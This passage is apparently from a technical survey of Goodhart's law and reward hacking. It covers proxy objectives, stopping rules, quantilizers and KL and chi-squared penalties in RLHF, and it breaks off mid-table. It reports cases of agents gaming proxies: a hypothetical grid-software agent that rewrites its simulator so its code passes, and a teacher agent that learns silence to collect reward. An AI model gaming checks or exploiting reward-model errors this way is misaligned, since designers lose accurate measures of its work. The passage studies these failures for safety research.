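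Russell wrote that unconstrained variables "often" go to extremes. In this model they always go to their minimum, because the model assumes that all attributes compete for the same resources. The model doesn't cover an attribute that uses none of these resources, such as the colour of the tiny smiles.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remarked that this result is unsurprising and that the final state may not be bad. For example, a council might divide 10 hectares between parks and playing fields and value every hectare equally. A robot told only about playing fields will turn all the parks into playing fields, but the true value, V, will stay at 10.

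Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that, for any level of V, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Here that means pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. This holds, for example, if the attributes' costs and benefits add together and each attribute brings less benefit per unit of resources as it grows. The council's equal swap fails this condition. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to cause an unlimited loss. If a school drops reading because its objective counts only mathematics, the loss is limited, because reading time can't fall below zero hours.

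Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push V below any level the designer names, whichever algorithm the robot uses. The compactness condition is also necessary. When it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could construct an incomplete proxy that the robot can optimize fully while V keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Their example is a system that recommends content on a website. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares may add up to at most 100. U includes only revenue and engagement. The numbers below assume that diversity and well-being start high.

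| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| U at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

V rises at first because revenue and engagement start out scarce and take few resources to increase. It then falls as the system takes resources from diversity and well-being, where they contributed more to V. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern whichever pair of attributes the designers put into U.

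The example shows the rise and fall but not unlimited loss. It squares the attributes, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources again. The system therefore stops at zero, and V ends only slightly below where it started. The theorem instead assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources.

The theorem also assumes that U increases with every attribute it includes, which is not true of a goal like filling a cauldron to a mark. The theorem might still apply to such limited tasks, because the broomstick could always make success a little more likely, so the probability of success could serve as one of these attributes.

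### Stopping the robot or rewriting its goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered two remedies. One requires the robot to leave every attribute outside U unchanged. Any gain in U is then a real gain, provided U values the attributes it mentions as the designer does. They acknowledged that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of things, the same problem that low-impact agents already had.

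In the other, the designer watches and can change U or switch the robot off at regular intervals. If the robot may waste resources, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. So they assumed an efficient robot that reduces an omitted attribute only as much as it needs to. The designer then includes in U whichever attributes currently bring her the most benefit per unit of resources.

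On the website, those are initially revenue and engagement. Once all four attributes reach 5, none has an advantage over the others, and she must stop the robot. V is then 20, the highest the resources allow. If she leaves the robot running, V ends up at 14.14.

This guarantee requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for people to react, and not to interfere with anyone who wants to change its goal. Both requirements are harder to meet with the powerful agents that worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom. They also make mildness depend on the designer's supervision, whereas the proposal on Arbital was for an agent that would be mild by itself.

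### Why true reward rises and then falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied Markov decision processes, the model Kosoy had used for quantilizers. A policy determines how much of its time an agent spends on each action in each state. The attainable divisions of time form a polytope whose corners correspond to policies that always choose the same action in a given state. Expected reward is linear in the division of time, so the vertex argument holds exactly, and at least one of the best policies is always at a corner.

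A shop robot with an eight-hour day can illustrate their explanation. The proxy gives 2 points per hour for stocking shelves, 1 for helping customers and none for standing idle. The owner would give 1 point for stocking and 2 for helping.

| Stage | Stocking | Helping | Idle | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 3 hours | 4 hours | 5 | 7 |
| No idle time left | 5 hours | 3 hours | 0 hours | 13 | 11 |
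| U at its maximum | 8 hours | 0 hours | 0 hours | 16 | 8 |

The robot first turns idle time into stocking, because that change raises U fastest. This also helps the owner. When the idle time runs out, the robot has reached a boundary of the polytope. It can then raise U further only by switching time from helping to stocking, and the owner loses a point for each hour switched.

In general, if the proxy U and the true reward V point in directions less than 90 degrees apart, an agent that starts inside the polytope and follows the steepest path will at first raise both. The agent has to turn each time it meets a wall. After a turn, V may start to fall, or it may keep rising, as it would for an owner who preferred stocking to helping. U rises more slowly after each turn, and Karwowski and colleagues argue that V becomes more likely to fall as U's rise slows.

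They turned this into a rule for stopping. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The agent should stop as soon as:

gain in U per unit of movement < sin θ × the fastest rate at which U could rise

In the shop, moving an hour from idling to stocking adds 2 points, the fastest possible rate. Moving an hour from helping to stocking adds 1, half that rate. The angle between the two sets of points is 60 degrees, and the half rate is below sin 60° (about 0.87), so the robot stops when the idle time runs out. If the owner knew that the angle was at most 30 degrees, the robot could continue, because sin 30° is 0.5 and no true reward within 30 degrees of the proxy would fall as hours moved from helping to stocking.

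Karwowski and colleagues proved that stopping there prevents V from falling. It is also the stopping point on the path that best protects the designers against the worst true reward within the angle θ. The reasoning resembles Taylor's game against an adversary, but uses an angle instead of an average hidden cost.

### How often the fall happened, and what stopping cost

They tested this in small simulated worlds: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and worlds with random connections between states. For each world they drew a true reward and another reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. V reached a peak and then fell in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 combinations of world, proxy and settings.

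In about four cases out of five, more optimization never lowered the true reward. When the researchers varied one setting at a time in random worlds, the average fall, including runs with no fall, was mostly below 3 percent of the range between the worst and best policies. Proxies further from the true reward produced larger falls, but distance explained only about 8 percent of the variation. Falls were slightly smaller for short-sighted agents, and the number of states made no clear difference.

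The 19.3 percent figure comes from randomly drawn rewards in worlds of a few hundred states, so it is weak evidence of how often a goal written by people would go wrong. People choose a proxy because it works on the cases they know, and they tend to leave out particular things, such as whatever is hard to measure. These habits could make a fall more or less common than it is with random rewards.

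The stopping rule removed the fall in every completed run, and all but 320 runs completed. But it usually achieved less true reward than full optimization. The figures below are for one of the two ways of varying how hard the agent optimizes, and the other gave similar results.

| World | Average true reward lost | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 21% | 9% |
| Grid | 31% | 22% |
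| Grid with one penalty-free path | 41% | 37% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42% |

The loss arises because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ would fall, even if most would keep rising. For the runs in which true reward fell, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line relating the size of the fall to the reward lost by stopping. On that line, stopping early gives a better result only if the fall would have been more than about a fifth of the whole range. They recommended their method for cases where avoiding a fall is essential, which seems right, since full optimization gave better average results in these worlds.

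The rule also needs a correct value of θ. If the true reward is further from the proxy than the designers think, the agent may in the worst case do as badly as one that never stops. Karwowski and colleagues suggested estimating θ from the amount of training data, or by having experts judge some of the agent's behaviour. They also sketched a way to lose less reward by giving the agent a more accurate proxy whenever the rule would otherwise stop it.

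A proxy can look close to the true reward and still be dangerous. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy is wrong in only one state, an intermediate step toward the goal, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so the goal brings little reward per step. The agent earns far more proxy reward by staying in the intermediate state forever.

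Other work studies how the proxy's errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that the outcome of optimization depends on whether the true goal or the error has the heavier tail, that is, which produces extreme values more often. If the goal does, optimization remains useful. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, optimization becomes useless and can then become harmful.

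For example, suppose the true quality of plans follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one plan in 10,000 is overrated by anything up to a million points. An agent that picks the best-rated of 100 plans will very probably see no overrated plans and choose one with a true quality of about 2.5. An agent that picks the best-rated of a million will see about 100 overrated plans and choose the most overrated, whose true quality is 0 on average. If overrated plans also tend to be bad, like the shifts that cracked the furnace lining, the second agent's choice will on average be worse than a plan picked at random.

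### How much a safe proxy must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much designers would have to tell an agent before they could safely let it optimize without limit. Their agent knows how its world works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. Such an objective is attractive because someone can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

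Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. "Contemporary value" is the best expected result from a policy chosen with no information about the world or what the designers want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. "Primordial value" is the best expected result when a very capable agent optimizes a goal unrelated to what the designers want. The researchers expect this to be much worse, because the agent would rearrange the world to pursue something meaningless. The designers set a safety threshold between the two baselines, and performance below it counts as catastrophic.

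A catastrophe here means doing worse than a threshold, which can be no higher than the value of the robot on the floor, and it need not kill anyone. The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with a proxy that counts power cuts and passed safety simulations. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns triggered by sensor readings, so the agent raises the readings needed to trigger them. It also rewrites the simulator so that its code keeps passing, and the grid is then at risk of a huge blackout.

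Theorem 1 sets a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must carry about the true reward, measured in bits:

information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × D

D reflects how hard it is to pick out a good outcome. It compares two biased coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and one whose probability of heads is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. If these are t and e, then:

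D = t × log₂(t/e) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − e))

Suppose one outcome in a million is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The primordial value is then 0.000001, with a standard deviation of 0.001, so e is about 0.0005. If the threshold t is 0.5, D is about 4.5 bits.

The other quantity, p, is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Marklund and colleagues define an outcome's attainability as the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the worlds the agent might be in. Designers do not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so a safe proxy has to contain alternatives.

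Somebody with many allergies might send a friend to an unfamiliar food market with a list of safe dishes. If each dish has a probability p = 1/1,000 of being on sale, the friend will check about 1,000 entries on average to find one. The list therefore has to be about 1/p dishes long, and each entry requires some information.

| Attainability of the most attainable outcome (p) | Minimum information if D is 4.5 bits |
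|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 450 bits |
| 1 in a million | 4.5 million bits, or about half a megabyte |
| 1 in a trillion | 4.5 trillion bits, or about half a terabyte |

If the proxy contains less than this, the expected result of maximizing it falls below the safety threshold, and the agent would do better to act at random.

For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of terabytes. The first figure looks too high, because writing down one exact outcome takes far more information than picking out any good one, and D measures only the latter. Making good outcomes a million times rarer than in the example above, one in a trillion, raises D only from 4.5 to about 9.5 bits. For D to reach a terabyte, good outcomes would have to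 be vastly rarer still. They might be that rare among all possible records, since most of those are random noise. But a simple rule could exclude the noise, and the theorem does not account for such rules.

### Whether values generalize

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Under that assumption, the person with allergies would have to list safe dishes one at a time. In practice she would write "no nuts and no shellfish", which covers thousands of dishes.

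Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation, and their Theorem 2 relaxes it. It divides outcomes into groups whose members share the same reward, and assumes the agent knows the groups. Rewards are still independent between groups. The minimum information has the same form as before, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable group.

They argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes may be attainable or unattainable together, so a group may be no easier to reach than any one of its members. That may hold for small groups of nearly identical outcomes, but is much less plausible for large ones. If 5,000 dishes contain no nuts, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on sale, the chance of finding at least one on sale is over 99 percent. The minimum then falls from 4,500 bits to about 4.5.

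So the strength of the conclusion depends on how well a modest number of rules captures what people value across everything a capable agent could bring about. This is close to the old disagreement about the complexity of value, which Arbital illustrated with the text of *Hamlet*. The theorem makes that disagreement more precise but does not settle it. People who think values follow learnable patterns will expect large groups and a small minimum. Others will answer that the patterns come from ordinary situations and fail in the strange situations a powerful agent could reach.

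The model also assumes that the true reward is independent of what is attainable, which is hard to accept literally. People developed their tastes in this world and often want things that are possible in it, such as food, sunlight and company. If attainable outcomes are better than average by human standards, a random goal is less disastrous than the model implies, and good outcomes are easier to specify. This probably matters less for an agent that could reach outcomes no human has experienced.

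*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that, however small the error allowed in a proxy, some proxy within that error is catastrophic when optimized. Showing that a proxy is nearly right therefore does not guarantee that maximizing it is safe. But the paper describes the proxy constructed in the proof as not very natural, and acknowledges that the theorem does not show how likely training is to produce one. It predicts that the most natural proxies will be well aligned if the allowed error is small.

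### A little optimization

Marklund and colleagues conclude that if designers cannot supply enough information, avoiding catastrophe with a fixed consequentialist objective requires limiting the agent's capabilities. They argue that the limited agent may still be better than no agent, and call this "Goldilocks' Law".

In their Theorem 3, the agent starts from a distribution over the best uninformed policies and moves away from it only as far as the proxy justifies. It maximizes:

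λ × expected proxy reward − distance from the starting distribution

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and λ sets how hard the agent optimizes. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λU), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A table with invented numbers shows the effect on 1,000 plans that start out equally likely: 900 ordinary ones (U = 0, V = 0.4), 99 good ones (U = 1, V = 0.9) and one harmful plan that the proxy overrates (U = 2, V = −1).

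| λ | Chance of the harmful plan | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 59% | −0.22 |
| 10 | 99.6% | −0.99 |

Marklund and colleagues proved that, however little information designers can convey, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero let the agent beat the contemporary value. The only other condition is that some starting policies are sometimes truly better than others. The first step away from the starting distribution then raises V on average, provided the proxy's errors are random and do not favour bad policies.

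This result is weaker than it may sound. The proof uses a proxy that is a faint copy of the true reward plus unbiased noise, and with a proxy that has systematic errors, even the first step might be a bad one. The theorem also doesn't show how large the gain is or how to find λ. In the table, designers who could see only U would have no reason to stop at 2. The foundry manager had the same problem when she kept lowering q.

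Unlike a quantilizer, this rule responds to how high a plan scores. If the harmful plan scored 200 instead of 2, the agent would be almost certain to choose it at λ = 1. A 0.1-quantilizer would choose it 1 percent of the time in either case. So a KL penalty limits how far the agent's behavior shifts overall, but it does not place a fixed limit on the probability of each action.

The case for limiting capability is strongest where designers can estimate how wrong the proxy is. Karwowski's rule needs an angle, a quantilizer needs an average hidden cost, and the website's designer needs to know when well-being has become scarce. Without such an estimate, designers know that some intermediate degree of optimization would be best but cannot identify it. Limits also cause losses, which ranged from 10 to 44 percent in the small worlds. Marklund and colleagues agree that limiting an agent reduces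 what it can achieve, and they regard reducing the risk without that loss as an open problem.

### Goals that change, and models that do not

They suggest limiting an agent by penalizing it for moving away from a base policy or by stopping its training early. Both methods limit how much the agent learns about its environment, and both are already in use.

Their other remedy is to drop the assumption that designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its world. People could instead correct the agent as they watch it, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and look for evidence in its surroundings of what people want. The person with allergies would then not need a list of 1,000 dishes, because her friend could call her from the market. Theorem 1 does not cover an agent like this. Regular corrections could produce steady improvement in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model,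 but Marklund and colleagues left the question of when such corrections prevent catastrophe to future work.

In March 2026, they wrote that most reported examples of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way its designers did not intend, were benign, and that designers could typically fix them by changing the objective. This is consistent with their theorems, since weak agents are safe in the model too. But it means that the evidence for catastrophe comes from the mathematics and its assumptions, not from any observed case.

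Marklund and colleagues claim in their abstract that the results apply to any objective that comes out of modern industrial AI development, but a trained model may not pursue the objective it was trained on. Companies often train a model by reinforcement learning, stop early and then freeze its parameters before releasing it. Marklund and colleagues point out that such a model is not explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective when people use it, although some researchers worry that it might behave as if it were. They call for research on the conditions under which frozen models are safe.

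## Limiting optimization in language models, 2022 to 2026

Chatbot developers already use both limits that Marklund and colleagues recommend, so researchers have been able to measure the effects of such limits. Developers start with a base model, which has learned to imitate human writing. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The score that the reward model gives an answer is the proxy, U, and the answer's real quality is V.

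In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains the model to write higher-scoring answers, usually with a KL penalty that reduces its reward when it moves away from the base model. In both methods, the base model serves as the base distribution γ.

### Best-of-n and the quantilizer

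If possible answers are ranked from 0 (the lowest score) to 1 (the highest), the best of n random answers has an average rank of n/(n + 1), which is about 0.99 for n = 100. The average rank for best-of-100 is therefore near the cutoff for the top 1 percent, while a 0.01-quantilizer always picks from within the top 1 percent.

| | 0.01-quantilizer | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the chosen answer | 0.995 | 0.990 |
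| Chance of choosing from outside the top 1 percent | 0 | 37% |
| Most it can multiply any answer's probability by | 100 | 100 |

There is a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 answers comes from the top 1 percent. Best-of-100 can choose only from 100 random draws, so it has the same cap as the quantilizer, and Taylor's limit on hidden costs also applies.

By Taylor's optimality theorem, no rule with this cap can score higher than the quantilizer, which explains why best-of-n ranks slightly lower. But best-of-n needs no estimate of where the top 1 percent begins. It shares the quantilizer's weakness over many steps if it chooses a new response at each turn of a conversation.

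### A limit on an average

KL divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from the base distribution:

KL = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / γ(a)), summing over all answers a

To calculate KL divergence, take the natural logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become, and average it over the answers the new policy gives. The result is in nats. A 0.01-quantilizer makes every answer it keeps 100 times as likely, so its divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.6 nats for n = 100.

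KL divergence is an average over answers, so limiting it does not limit how much more likely any single answer can become. Suppose the base model would give a certain harmful answer once in a billion attempts. A policy that gives it once in 100 attempts has made it ten million times as likely, yet its divergence from the base model can be only 0.15 nats. With a divergence of 3.6 nats, a policy could give the answer about one time in five. Best-of-100 has the same divergence but would give the answer at most once in 10 million attempts.

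Making the answer rarer hardly helps. If the base model gave it once in a trillion attempts, a limit of 3.6 nats would still allow it about one time in seven. Only an answer that the base model would never give is ruled out, because the logarithm of its probability would be infinite.

Whether training leads a policy to use its budget this way depends on the reward model. As in Marklund's rule, the best policy under a KL penalty weights each answer according to its score, so a harmful answer becomes common only if the reward model scores it far above ordinary answers.

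### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied how far engineers could safely optimize against a reward model. Because human comparisons are expensive, the researchers replaced people with a reward model that had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and called its score the gold reward. This model labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and tracked how the gold reward changed.

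The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these formulas:

Best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its training data. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for n up to 60,000.

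With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its highest gold reward, 1.25, at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. Drawing 22,000 answers lowers the reward only to 1.2, because the divergence grows slowly, with the logarithm of n.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data both gave higher gold rewards, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were almost useless. A larger language model gained less from optimization but reached its peak at about the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, which is a reason not to compare methods by KL divergence. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by the proxy reward model's score.

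Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty let the small model's score rise further for a given divergence, but the gold reward depended only on the divergence, so the penalty helped it no more than stopping the training early would have. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings, and they switched the penalty off in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

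They explained the fall mainly as what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure. If the reward model had only random errors of a simple kind, the gold reward would keep rising, but more slowly than the score. But a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then keep rewarding length even when answers are far too long. They had seen optimized models write very long answers to prompts that called for short ones.

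Gao and colleagues' experiment could not measure any difference between the labels and what people want, because a model supplied the labels. They also thought that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and expected that stronger ones might not follow the same pattern.

In 2024 another group found that methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, produce the same curve as reinforcement learning. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold reward. Small models and models with a tight KL budget relied more on simple features such as length.

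### Finding the peak

Engineers who know that the true reward will rise and then fall still have to find where to stop optimizing. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied this problem for methods that choose among finished answers. They compared it to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

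For best-of-n and several related methods, the average true reward provably changes direction at most once as optimization increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, a simple search can find the peak.

Suppose an answer's true value equals its rank on the proxy, except that the top 5 percent of answers are worthless. The average true value is then:

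| n | Best-of-n | Quantilizer with the same cap (q = 1/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0 |

Under mild optimization the quantilizer does better, because best-of-n often picks a mediocre answer. At n = 10 best-of-n does better, picking a worthless answer 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the quantilizer. Both methods fail at n = 50, and an engineer could not tell this from the proxy scores.

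Khalaf and colleagues find the peak with the HedgeTune algorithm, which needs both proxy and true scores for a sample of answers. They tested it on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, after reversing the relationship between the proxy and the true reward among the top-scoring answers. They also used a softer version of best-of-n, which picks at random among the n answers but favors the higher-scoring ones. When the relationship was reversed for the top 5 percent, the tuned version achieved about 10 percent more true reward than plain best-of-n for n of about 50 or more.

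A more realistic test used small reward models, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. A stronger reward model measured true quality. Tuning again found the peak in true quality when there was one. In runs where the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting ignored the proxy and used the base model.

The method requires measuring V at least once, on a sample. That is reasonable when engineers have a slow but trustworthy judge and need a fast substitute. It does not help designers who cannot recognize a bad answer, and a sample can miss a rare disaster.

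### How much data a limit needs

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If engineers train a reward model on M comparisons and let the policy move at most K nats from the base model, the improvement in true reward grows roughly as:

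√(the smaller of ln M and K)

The reasoning is that each limit separately restricts how well a policy can select good answers. In the model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), even with complete information about the rewards. A policy trained on M comparisons has information about at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M draws is only about σ√(2 ln 2M) above average.

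By this rule, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons that bear on a typical prompt. With 1,000 such comparisons, it should be around 7 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 2,700. This is a rough guide, because the upper and lower limits that Aouad and colleagues prove do not match exactly. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one can let the policy exploit the reward model's mistakes.

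Under this rule, collecting more data is also an inefficient way to improve safety. Ignoring constants, doubling the improvement requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, which would take 300,000 comparisons to about 8 × 10²¹.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy size, √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 percent.

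The data are stronger evidence against fast growth than for this particular formula. For the same proxy, plain ln M explained 99.0 percent, and it did slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. With the larger proxies and clean labels, statistical tests favored √(ln M). Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

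The bell curve in this model matters a great deal, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what can go wrong without it. In that paper, the proxy U is the true value V plus an error, and the result depends on how often the error is very large. Large errors become rare at least exponentially fast as their size grows if the error is light-tailed, and more slowly if it is heavy-tailed.

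Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t². A policy that gives such answers with probability 10/t, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises the average score by at least 10 points, whatever the value of t.

| Error (t) | Base model's chance of a larger error | New policy's chance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.6 nats |
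| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats |

Kwa and colleagues proved that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any target score while its KL divergence from the base model shrinks towards zero, so no KL penalty can prevent it from exploiting those errors. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a policy needs a divergence of at least 50 nats to gain an average of 10 points from them.

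The policy in the last row acts like the base model 99,999 times in 100,000, so its average V is about the same as the base model's unless the overrated answers are very harmful. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimization achieves nothing. But the policy also makes the overrated answers ten million times as likely, which matters if they are dangerous.

Kwa and colleagues also considered an agent that picks at random among all answers above a score threshold, which is close to a quantilizer with a shrinking q. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of V, and V itself has a much lighter tail, the agent's average V falls back to the base model's as the threshold rises. So a quantilizer also stops being useful when it optimizes too hard, although its cap on each answer's probability still holds.

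They then checked two openly available reward models. Scores for tens of thousands of text samples roughly followed a bell curve, except for one ambiguous set of random inputs. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. The best example they found was so unlikely under the language model that producing it 1 percent of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence from that model and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. This is fairly reassuring, though they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts.

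Light-tailed errors alone do not guarantee that V keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues proved that it does if the errors are also independent of the true value, but V still fell in Gao's experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that whatever leads a reward model to overrate an answer also tends to make the answer worse. If so, the KL penalty cannot be the only reason RLHF has worked as well as it has.

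### What an imitator cannot rule out

The KL penalty also assumes that the base model is a good standard of ordinary behavior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that an imitator is a weaker standard than the people it imitates. Suppose that people never take a certain action, but the imitator, being uncertain, assigns it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The imitator is still very close to the people, and a policy that takes the action 1 time in 1,000 is very close to the imitator, yet the policy's KL divergence from the people is infinite.

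Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and gives simpler ones more weight. When something new happens, one explanation is that people will behave as before, and another is that they will switch to maximizing U after such an event. Past data can't rule out the second, because no such event has happened before. If the instruction for the switch takes 20 extra bits to write down, the imitator must give the second explanation at least about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent can then adopt this behavior while diverging from the imitator by about 14 nats in total, however long the behavior continues.

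More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that nobody has seen before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues mention that developers of self-driving cars still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No real system is an ideal imitator, so the researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral writing the student's lines, and earned more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty for each token (a word or part of a word), but the agent ignored the penalty once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a larger penalty kept it from learning at all. So they gave the agent a firm budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

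With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to reply with nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model expected more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent of cases and to the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent.

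A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does only once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a polite student with silence in even one real conversation in 22,000. So the agent was probably much further from real people than from the base model that imitates them. If silence had a 1 in 22,000 chance under the base model, a 0.01-quantilizer that picked whole conversations could make it up to 100 times as likely, but would still be silent in at most 1 conversation in 220.

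In longer conversations, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a total budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, although the budget per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise engineers to think about the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

Their remedy is a more cautious imitator. For each action, it considers every plausible model of the people it imitates and uses the lowest probability any of them gives. If three models put the chance of an action at 0.2, 0.1 and 0, it uses 0, where an ordinary imitator might use an average. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a person for help. With high probability, a policy that stays within a KL budget of this imitator also stays within the same budget of the people themselves. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build one. Even with a perfect imitator,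 the KL budget would limit only the policy's average divergence from it.

### A steeper penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed changing the penalty instead. *Correlated Proxies* starts from the idea that designers pick a proxy because it correlates with what they want in ordinary behavior. They call a proxy "r-correlated" if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking, as they define it, occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

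Their penalty uses chi-squared (χ²) divergence. This is the average of the ratio π/γ, minus 1, where KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm. They proved that:

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × (gain in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. For a q-quantilizer, χ² is 1/q − 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and proxy scores follow a bell curve. A 0.2-quantilizer has a χ² of 4 and raises U by 1.4, so the formula guarantees a gain in V of at least 0.25. A 0.01-quantilizer raises U by 2.7, but its χ² is 99 and the guaranteed minimum gain in V drops to about −4. The furnace example showed the same thing using an average hidden cost instead of a correlation.

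Because χ² uses the ratio itself, it punishes large increases in rare answers much more heavily than KL divergence does. Best-of-100 has a χ² of 49 and a KL divergence of 3.6 nats. If engineers set each kind of limit at that level, the most often a policy could give one particular rare answer is:

| Kind of limit | One-in-a-billion answer | One-in-a-trillion answer |
|---|---|---|
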